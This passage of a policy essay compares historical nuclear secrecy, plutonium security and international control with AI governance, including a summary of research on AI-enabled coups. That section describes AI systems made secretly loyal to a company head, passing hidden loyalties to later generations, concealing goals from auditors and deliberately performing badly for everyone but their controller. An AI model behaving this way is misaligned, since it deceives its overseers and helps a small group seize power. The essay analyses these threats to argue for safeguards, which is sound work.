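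**Failure of ordinary checks.** Democracies have kept nuclear secrets for decades and remained democracies. Harold Relyea (1981), writing in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change*, traces American atomic secrecy to the Second World War and examines its implications for democracy and individual rights. The United States has maintained that secrecy ever since while continuing to hold elections. In the same issue, John Shattuck (1981) counts nuclear power as part of the "national security state", in which the government's view of national security changes how far constitutional rights extend. He cites cases including *Korematsu*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Emergency powers can do terrible harm to some people even while a country remains self-governing.

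The nuclear precedent is the best historical evidence against this whole argument, but it transfers poorly to AI for two reasons. First, a hydrogen bomb can't be used to govern a country, because it doesn't help anyone arrest a journalist or win a lawsuit. AI could help with both. Second, a nuclear arsenal takes thousands of people to build, guard and operate, and any of them might refuse an illegal order. AI could replace the people whose refusal would otherwise be a check on power.

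### Why a coup needs people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The systems that existed when it was published in April 2025 were far less capable.

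Even dictators rely on soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies, and workers to turn up. In 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and his attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than do it. A third official obeyed, but by then the public knew something was badly wrong.

Coups can succeed with very few active participants. Davidson and colleagues mention one by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and another by ten in Ghana in 1981. But those plotters also needed the rest of the army not to intervene. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there tend to be loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

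The arithmetic that Sotos applied to attackers also shows why the number of collaborators matters. Suppose that each person who learns of a plot has a 5 per cent chance of independently reporting it. A plot that needs 100 people then has about a 0.6 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with 60 per cent for ten people and 86 per cent for three. The 5 per cent is invented, but at any fixed rate of reporting, a plot that needs fewer people is more likely to stay secret. If machines can do the work of 97 of the 100, most of this protection against a coup disappears. Disobedience after the coup also becomes less effective, because the new ruler can use machines to replace strikers, and eventually even supporters.

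### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI loyal to institutional leaders.* A head of state could openly insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, and in some situations the robots would then carry out an illegal order, even if nobody had planned a coup. Good rules are hard to write because officials have legitimate authority and laws are often ambiguous. In a war or a crisis, people may deploy the robots before solving this problem.

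An AI system could be secretly loyal to someone other than the institution it appears to serve. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. Once AI does the company's research, the chief executive could tell the current systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until systems that controlled weapons had it.

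Researchers have already built simple models that conceal their goals. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, auditors who could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while auditors with access to its training data found it. It is encouraging that the objective could be detected, but the result is also a reason to worry about secrecy, because a developer that withholds its training data, even for good reasons, prevents auditors from using the best test.

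*Exclusive access.* A few people might control far better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ computing operations per second available by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between a million and ten billion simulated workers, all of whom could work for one person.

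A short lead could also become a long one after AI takes over AI research. Davidson puts a 40 per cent chance on AI making three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months.

Restriction matters most to this last route. Companies are unlikely to give the public access to AI that can design weapons, and they may deny it to most of their own staff as the dangers grow. But a chief executive can demand an exemption by citing productivity, and a president can do so by citing national security. A rule meant to keep this AI from terrorists can therefore leave it with the people best placed to stage a coup.

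The routes also reinforce one another. A leader with exclusive access could ask AI how to get obedient systems into the army, or use openly loyal systems to build secretly loyal ones. Secretly loyal systems could perform badly for everyone except the person they serve.

Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high", but their evidence consists mostly of scenarios. The most dramatic ones require armies to deploy fully autonomous weapons widely, and armies have reasons to be careful about that. Slower routes don't require such weapons. For example, a government that replaced its civil servants with obedient AI could enforce laws selectively against its opponents and gradually weaken the courts.

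### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want three kinds of safeguard in place before AI can give real help with a coup. The first is a set of rules under which developers train AI to follow the law and refuse to help insert secret loyalties, while armies buy AI from several providers and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to seize power.

Technical measures would then enforce the rules. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, separate teams would control different stages of training, and developers would take a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that any tampering would leave a trace. These defences have to work against a company's most senior executives as well as outsiders, whereas ordinary information security often assumes that those executives can be trusted.

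The remaining safeguards give more people the knowledge and power to intervene. How widely to share a capability depends on what it does:

| Capability | Who should have access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them | Wide release would help terrorists and hostile states |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then others | Defenders need time to repair weaknesses |
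| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors | They can look for secret loyalties |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | Usually the public | Nobody should be able to outwit everyone else |

Davidson and colleagues accept some restriction, because they think some capabilities are too dangerous to publish. They object above all to only one party having access to a capability. They worry even about capabilities that nobody is officially allowed to use, because one person who got round the safeguards would be the only user.

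A powerful leader could try to abolish the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues reply that some safeguards are hard for a leader to remove alone, such as terms in a contract between a company and a government. They also think many potential usurpers are opportunists, who would never plan to seize power unless an easy opportunity arose. This is plausible for a chief executive with a board and competitors, but less reassuring for a popular president in wartime, who can claim that each safeguard helps the enemy.

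### Plutonium and the police, 1975 to 1977

People had a version of this argument half a century ago about nuclear power. Reactors produce plutonium, but it stays mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief would need massive lead containers to carry it. *Reprocessing* separates the plutonium chemically so that power companies can recycle it as fuel. Once separated, it is easy to carry and usable in a bomb. In the mid-1970s, American and British officials expected to use separated plutonium in large quantities.

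Ayres (1975), in *Policing Plutonium*, argued that guarding plutonium fuel would damage civil liberties. His first point was that measuring the material was not enough, so the authorities would also have to investigate the workers. American rules let a plant's accounts be wrong by 0.5 per cent, so a plant that handled two tonnes of plutonium a year could lose ten kilograms, more than the roughly six in the Nagasaki bomb, without raising an alarm.

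In 1974 Congress authorised checks on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people with access to nuclear material. At one nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma, the company made workers take lie-detector tests and asked whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters, had taken part in anti-nuclear activities or had slept with a colleague. Ayres found it hard to see what the answers had to do with stealing plutonium. But he feared that even a tiny improvement in security would seem worth the intrusion if it might prevent the destruction of a city.

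He expected the authorities to watch outsiders as well. A report for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, had recommended infiltrating groups that might steal plutonium. Courts placed few limits on informers, and judges almost never refused a wiretap, approving all 816 applications in 1971 and rejecting five of 860 in 1972.

The threat to civil liberties would be much greater after a theft. Well-wrapped plutonium is hard to detect from a distance, so the police would have to search whole neighbourhoods house by house, and the government might declare martial law. Ayres did not think judges would stop them. He concluded that liberty should be protected before recycling began, and he wanted the Commission to publish a statement of recycling's effects on civil liberties, as it already had to do for the natural environment.

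In Britain, a Royal Commission chaired by the nuclear physicist Sir Brian Flowers had similar fears. In *Nuclear Power and the Environment* (Flowers, 1976), the commissioners wrote that an effective security organisation would have to infiltrate dangerous groups and monitor nuclear employees and members of the public. It would also need powers to search, and to clear whole areas in an emergency. Flowers supported nuclear power, which made the warning hard to dismiss. The commissioners wanted Britain to avoid relying on plutonium if there was a reasonable alternative, and they thought it remarkable that they found no unease about the matter in any official document they had seen.

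The energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament that the government already took strict measures to protect plutonium (Hansard, 1976). In its fuller reply, the government promised to consider security when designing nuclear systems, partly to reduce the need for measures that might threaten civil liberties (Hansard, 1977). In December, an MP moved that Britain should not create a plutonium-based economy without full regard for existing liberties (Hansard, *Nuclear Energy*, 1977).

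### What became of the forecast

President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the US in 1977, largely because India had used plutonium from reprocessing in its 1974 nuclear test and he did not want other countries to follow. *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection of excerpts by the Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR, includes an American assessment that recycling would expose weapons material to theft and diversion, and that these risks "weigh strongly" against it. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but for decades no company found the business worth restarting.

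Britain and France went ahead with reprocessing. Britain continued at Sellafield until 2022 and accumulated roughly 140 tonnes of civil plutonium. France still reprocesses fuel at La Hague and uses the recycled plutonium in ordinary power stations. Flowers had said he was concerned about the next fifty years, not the next decade. That period ended in 2026, so we can now compare the forecast with what happened.

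The part about routine security largely came true. Both countries vet people who work with plutonium, and armed officers guard the sites and shipments. Britain now has a special police force for civil nuclear sites. But neither country has declared martial law or searched a city for plutonium, and both still change their governments by election. Undercover British police infiltrated the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in the 1980s, but they also infiltrated many other political groups, so plutonium is a poor explanation for this.

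The United States avoided the plutonium economy and still acquired much of what Ayres feared. Diamond (1981) describes barriers, surveillance systems and the use of deadly force at American nuclear facilities a few years after Carter's decision. Electronic surveillance of the public later grew enormously in the name of counter-terrorism, even though there was no commercial plutonium to protect. If a country that gave up reprocessing ended up with at least as much surveillance as two that kept it, reprocessing was probably not an important cause of it.

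This doesn't refute Ayres and Flowers entirely. Their worst predictions were about what would follow a major theft, and no such theft is known to have happened in either country. The plutonium economy also stayed smaller than planners had expected, since Britain and France both shut down the fast breeder reactors that were supposed to run on plutonium. And the warnings may have helped to prevent what Ayres and Flowers predicted. The physical danger was real, even though the outcome was good. Flowers thought a crude terrorist bomb might explode with the force of a few tonnes of TNT, or perhaps a hundred, but in 1994 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences put the figure at one to ten kilotons.

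The nuclear case supports the claim that restriction requires some monitoring and coercion, but on a scale that democracies could absorb. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the restricted technology gives the gatekeeper a tool for ruling people. Guarding plutonium does not give a policeman more power over the public, but a small group guarding the world's best AI systems could use them to gain such power.

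### One Western AGI project or several

The plutonium dispute was about whether to have the technology at all, but a more pressing question for AI is how many organisations should develop it. Some in the US, including a congressional commission, have called for a "Manhattan Project" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how a single project and several projects would affect racing, information security and power.

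A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, so it would have less reason to cut corners. The difference may be modest, because regulators could restrain several companies, and companies also compete to look safer and expose one another's faults.

Pooling the West's chips could either ease or intensify the race with China. The West might develop AI faster and gain a longer lead, which would leave it more time for testing and less reason to race. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. A large government project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had presented it to the public as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause when a pause was most valuable.

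*Information security.* A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, probably with help from the government's best experts. It would also be a much more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack earlier and harder. Forethought does not know which effect would matter more for the theft of model weights. It expects centralising to work better against ordinary criminals than against China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

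Forethought is sure that a single project would increase the concentration of power, but not by how much. The project would have no competitor with the expertise to notice a secret loyalty. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Rules could reduce these effects by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But a monopoly would share its models only as long as someone forced it to, because it wouldn't face the risk of bankruptcy that makes companies in a competitive market share their products.

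Researchers at Forethought tentatively oppose centralising AI development because they are fairly certain it would increase the concentration of power and less certain of its benefits. They expect China to speed up in response, and they think regulation could handle racing among Western companies. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if regulation fails, China lacks the chips to speed up, or the government cannot protect more than one project. They put the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and someone who puts it much higher could reasonably prefer whichever arrangement makes that catastrophe least likely.

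Critics focus on information security. They argue that several projects are only as secure as the weakest, since a thief needs to rob only one, and that giving more people access creates more potential spies and gossips. Simple arithmetic supports them at first. If four projects each have a 5 per cent chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is about 18.5 per cent. A single project would be safer even if its greater prominence tripled its risk to 15 per cent.

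Two things weaken this reply. First, thefts may not be independent. If a foreign agency can break into either all four projects or none of them, the chance of a theft stays close to 5 per cent however many projects there are. Second, the project with the weakest security may not have the best model, so the thief would get something less dangerous. Still, the critics have identified a real drawback of having several projects, especially if all of them are at the frontier and their security standards differ.

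The number of projects may matter less than how they are organised. Forethought likes a design that would limit a central project to safety testing and the first, most expensive stage of training. The project would then have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. It could have a single set of strong security measures without keeping all the benefits for itself. But the companies would depend on it for every new model, and Forethought has not found a convincing way to make such a powerful project follow the rules.

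## Secrecy: nuclear knowledge from 1939 to the Progressive case

Secrecy restricts a technology by controlling who learns how it works. In *self-censorship*, the discoverers agree not to publish. In a project divided into *compartments*, managers tell each worker only what their job requires. Under *state classification*, the law makes it a crime to pass on certain information, even for people who never agreed to keep it secret. Americans tried all three with nuclear weapons between 1939 and 1979.

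### Szilard's appeal and the Paris group

Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions even before anyone knew which element could sustain one. In 1935 he proposed sharing dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, British physicists responded coolly. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money, because he had patented the idea.

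In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. If each split nucleus released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard, who had moved to New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a possibility he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming the worst.

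On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was studying the same question. He said he might send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium research and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

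The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. Fermi reluctantly accepted the majority's wish for secrecy and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

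Joliot refused because he believed in open science and his group needed published discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. The French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia University. They had seen a news release wrongly suggesting that Americans had already announced the main result. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

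On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart thinks the secrecy campaign had come "within an inch of success". That seems generous, because German physicists already knew that uranium could be split and could have counted the neutrons themselves. But with war only months away, even a short delay to the German programme would have been valuable.

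### How American physicists came to agree

Szilard continued to keep what results he could out of print. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor and asked the journal not to print it. He persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis, and Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, to hold back a paper in which Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to agree.

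The American measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs may have been the most important secret of the period. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many, and carbon is a cheap candidate. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many, so they relied on heavy water and never got enough. But the secrecy also kept the measurement from America's British allies. They had followed refugees from the French group in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice, and the measurement could have corrected them.

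In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step towards making plutonium. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors proposing a voluntary plan in which a committee would review every paper on fission. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks it controlled American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

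France was collapsing by then, which made scientists more willing to agree to Breit's plan. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed it six months earlier. Breit's task was also easier than Szilard's had been, because he needed the cooperation of journals in one country, while Szilard had needed that of every competing laboratory in several countries. It also helped Breit that scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when the war began.

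The secrecy was meant to be temporary. APS News (2024) describes an April 1946 statement in favour of releasing research withheld during the war. According to the statement, the army wanted to relax its restrictions where it safely could.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

The army took over the bomb project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves ran it on a need-to-know basis. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

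Compartments limited how much any one spy or careless worker could give away. They also kept the project secret from people with a good claim to know. As a senator, Harry Truman led an investigation into wasteful war spending, and he agreed not to look into the project's enormous plants. He learned what they were for only after he became president in April 1945.

Szilard had campaigned for secrecy, but he was also the most persistent critic of compartments. His own scheme would have let cooperating laboratories read one another's manuscripts. In February 1944 he prepared notes for a conversation with Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research. *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944) gives an example of the harm compartments did. From autumn 1940, officials stopped groups working on related uranium problems from exchanging views freely. At Columbia, Szilard and Fermi studied fission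 while Harold Urey studied how to separate uranium-235, the rare form that a bomb needs. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements, but they had too little contact with Urey to realise that separated uranium could make a lightweight bomb. A handful of British physicists, who could talk to one another, did realise it, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalizing information had delayed the bomb by at least 18 months. His best guess was that it could otherwise have been ready around the spring of 1944.

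The example is convincing, but the total is less so. In his notes, Szilard also blames a shortage of money before 1942 and the choice of an engineering firm, which he says delayed the work by four months. Good ideas alone could not produce uranium, and Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that the scientists' work was one of many critical components of the project. Szilard could also be wrong about industrial matters. He gave both the reactors at Hanford and the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge hardly better than even odds of working, and both worked.

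Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception to the rules. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific meetings because he thought the hardest problems required them. Two of the most valuable Soviet spies, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, worked there. Stricter compartmentalization might have limited what they learned, though Fuchs would have known a great deal anyway because he worked on the plutonium bomb's design.

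### How long the monopoly lasted

Secrecy could itself reveal that a country was working on a bomb. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. The Kremlin also had better evidence, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* traces the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports on British and American work that arrived soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) describes documents, released by Russian intelligence in 1992, that show how much detail Soviet spies collected.

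American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Groves | 1945 | As late as 1965 |
| Scientists' conference in Denver | December 1945 | Between late 1948 and late 1950 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, according to the Nuclear Museum's chronology. Three weeks later, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

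The gap between forecast and test reflects how badly the officials who held the secrets misjudged the Soviet Union, not how much time secrecy gained. Groves was confident largely because he thought Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too scarce. The scientists in Denver, who expected other countries to succeed regardless of American secrecy, were much more accurate.

The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If he is right, perfect secrecy would have delayed the first Soviet test until about 1951. The estimate is plausible because Soviet physicists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in 1951. It also suggests that even perfect secrecy could do little against a determined state with good physicists. The United States had revealed the most useful fact, that a bomb would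 work, at Hiroshima. A few days later it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project's science and organisation.

The value of an extra year or two depends on what people do with it. Nobody could build a reliable defence against atomic bombs in that time, and talks on international control had failed by the end of 1946. Secrecy may have made agreement harder. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal in those talks, that secrecy can undermine support for cooperation.

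### Information that is born secret

After the war, the law was unclear about what a private physicist could publish on the bomb. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group who ran into trouble for this reason after they wrote a book from open sources and sent it to a publisher in early 1946. They insisted that any Russian or Chinese physicist could learn the same things from the Smyth Report and recent journals.

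Congress answered the question that summer with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a legal category called *restricted data*. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission chose to release. Unlike ordinary classified information, restricted data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, without an official having to decide that it is sensitive, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Anyone who disclosed it in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

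A revised Act in 1954 let private companies explore nuclear power. But Shea (2003) explains in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* that the government regards information on atomic weapons as "born classified", even if somebody develops it without federal help. The law can therefore forbid physicists without clearance from sharing their own ideas.

The 1946 Act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. It might have wanted one anyway, but the Act ruled out continuing the wartime partnership instead.

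Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They suggest that it may have helped limit nuclear weapons to nine states and no known terrorist group. The scarcity of uranium-235 and plutonium explains that record at least as well. The chips that train frontier models are sold commercially, so preventing AI proliferation would depend more on classifying research than preventing nuclear proliferation has.

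### The Oppenheimer hearing

Keeping a secret requires someone to decide who may know it, and that person can use the power against people who disagree. In June 1943, security officers recommended ending their surveillance of Szilard. Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", because even one letter every three months could pass on vital information.

Oppenheimer's case was more serious. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953. *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) recounts his hearing before a security panel the following spring. Of the 24 charges, 23 concerned his communist associations and related conduct, and the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The panel found him loyal but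 voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed by four to one, a day before the clearance was due to expire.

There were real security grounds for revoking Oppenheimer's clearance, since he admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend who had sounded him out on passing information to the Soviet Union. But the Commission knew about this when it cleared him in 1947. By 1954 the country was far more afraid of communists, Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb, and the Commission's new chairman, Lewis Strauss, was his enemy. The Commission's majority said that his opinions on the bomb played no part in its decision, but the panel's majority had called his conduct in that matter disturbing.

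The procedure was also unfair. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to Strauss. His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

The hearing is good evidence that officials used secrecy rules against a dissenter, even though his own conduct had given them some grounds. Oppenheimer kept his liberty and his post at Princeton. He could still criticise nuclear policy in public, but he could no longer see the classified information behind it.

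### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin that planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote the article, believed that secrecy prevented the public from debating nuclear weapons, and he set out to show that an outsider could discover how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no clearance, so he read published articles and encyclopedias, toured weapons factories and interviewed people who worked on the subject.

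The editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's weapons work, to check its accuracy. The department replied that much of the draft was restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction that would last until a trial.

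Lawyers call blocking publication in advance a *prior restraint*. American courts presume that it is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, as Mark and Scher explain. The government failed to meet that standard in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers were about past events and no statute had authorised an injunction against printing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did authorise one here.

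He accepted that the article did not explain how to build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", leaving nobody to enjoy that freedom.

Warren compared how bad the mistakes would be and said much less about how likely they were. Suppose publication raises the probability of a catastrophe by p, the catastrophe would do harm H, and suppressing the article does harm C. Suppression is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C. If H is the end of civilisation, almost any p above zero seems enough, and the same reasoning would justify suppressing a physics textbook.

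In this case p was probably tiny, because a country needs a working atomic bomb and a large industry before it can build a hydrogen bomb, and such a country would have physicists at least as capable as Morland. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, supported the government's case. Its best reply was that harmless facts can become dangerous once somebody puts them together. This has some force, because sorting true clues from false ones takes effort, but Morland had managed it as a journalist with no clearance.

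By suing, the department also revealed that the draft was substantially right. If it had ignored the draft, readers would have had only a journalist's guess. Morland and the editors turned down security clearances, which would have bound them to silence, so they could not read the secret part of the case against the article. A researcher working for the defence then found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Officials said they had declassified it by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place.

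The case ended because of Chuck Hansen, a Californian computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. He wrote his own account of the hydrogen bomb in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its lawsuit the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No known weapons programme has depended on the article.

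An appeals court had heard the case a few days earlier but never ruled on it, so no higher court has decided whether "born secret" is constitutional when applied to a private citizen's own work. Mark and Scher expect any attempt to classify AI research to face the same test as the injunction did. The government would have to persuade a judge that a particular paper poses an immediate danger, which would be difficult for research whose risks depend on models that do not exist yet.

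### The withheld findings of December 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026, they practised a form of self-censorship, though in close consultation with a government. They also tightened the safeguards on their models, including the ones only their own staff use, to stop anyone from using them to devise further attacks on common encryption.

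Very few people could check the claim, and independent cryptographers, banks and hospitals had nothing to examine. Each company's researchers could check their own findings, which the companies reported to the US government. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and "valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the affected algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. His statement is useful corroboration, but his agency depended on the Americans for access.

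Outside experts could assess the work that Anthropic did publish. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released its theoretical attack on post-quantum standards that same week, independent cryptographers were able to say that the attack was impractical. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains how outsiders can check the attacks published in July. For the attack on HAWK, anyone can run the code on a weakened version and see whether it recovers keys. The faster attack on AES is harder to verify. Even with a computer-checked proof, experts still have to confirm that the theorem has been stated correctly.

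If the secret attack breaks a system completely, the companies could prove it without publishing their method. An outsider could create a test key for them to break. But that would show attackers which system is vulnerable. If the attack only makes code-breaking somewhat faster, there may be no such simple demonstration. Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the government has disclosed which is the case.

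The uncertainty also unsettled investors. Caputo and colleagues report that Bitcoin plunged while shares in security companies soared.

The case for withholding a method is even stronger here than it was for the bomb, because defenders can use the delay to replace weak encryption. The time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability is an *adaptation buffer* if people can use it to build defences. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse. Nobody knows how long the buffer will last. Physicists in Paris and New York detected the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other in 1939, and two AI companies have now separately found weaknesses in current cryptography, so a third discoverer may soon follow.

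Organisations that have to use this time, such as hospitals, can't tell whether they have six months or four years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, but the British agency has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems.

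## International ownership and inspection: from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Knowing how a bomb works is of little use without enriched uranium or plutonium. Officials who doubted that the American secret would last therefore looked for a way to control the material internationally, and two designs have competed ever since. Under *international ownership*, only an international body may run the mines, enrichment plants and reactors that could contribute to a bomb. Under *national ownership with inspection*, governments run them and promise not to make weapons, and foreign inspectors check that they comply. The United States proposed international ownership in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. Most countries have since accepted inspection under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

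### Why inspection alone seemed too weak

In January 1946 the State Department recruited five consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were the nuclear physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Their report is called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* because they worked for a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state.

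Within two months, the consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had started with, a treaty banning atomic weapons and a corps of inspectors to enforce it (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*). Their main objection was that peaceful and military work share many of the same steps. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, so an inspector who finds one running learns little about what its owner intends. They cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant against its own government would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also need to know where a country's scientists, and probably its students, were working.

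The consultants doubted that capable people would want a policing job, and thought it might attract the sort of man who had joined Prohibition squads. An agency that only policed would also fall behind technically, and its inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them. Worst of all, a government that suspected another of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

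### Dangerous and safe activities

They proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own or control the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. They called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, using it to produce plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon.

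| Reserved for the authority | Open to governments and companies under licence |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Making and separating plutonium | Power reactors that run on "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

This division would have made the inspectors' work much easier. They would not have to find out what a mine was for, because any uranium mine that the authority didn't run would be illegal. The authority's own geologists and engineers would do much of the watching during their ordinary work. The consultants suggested that if these staff suspected a site they had no right to enter, they might take their evidence to the International Court and ask it to request access.

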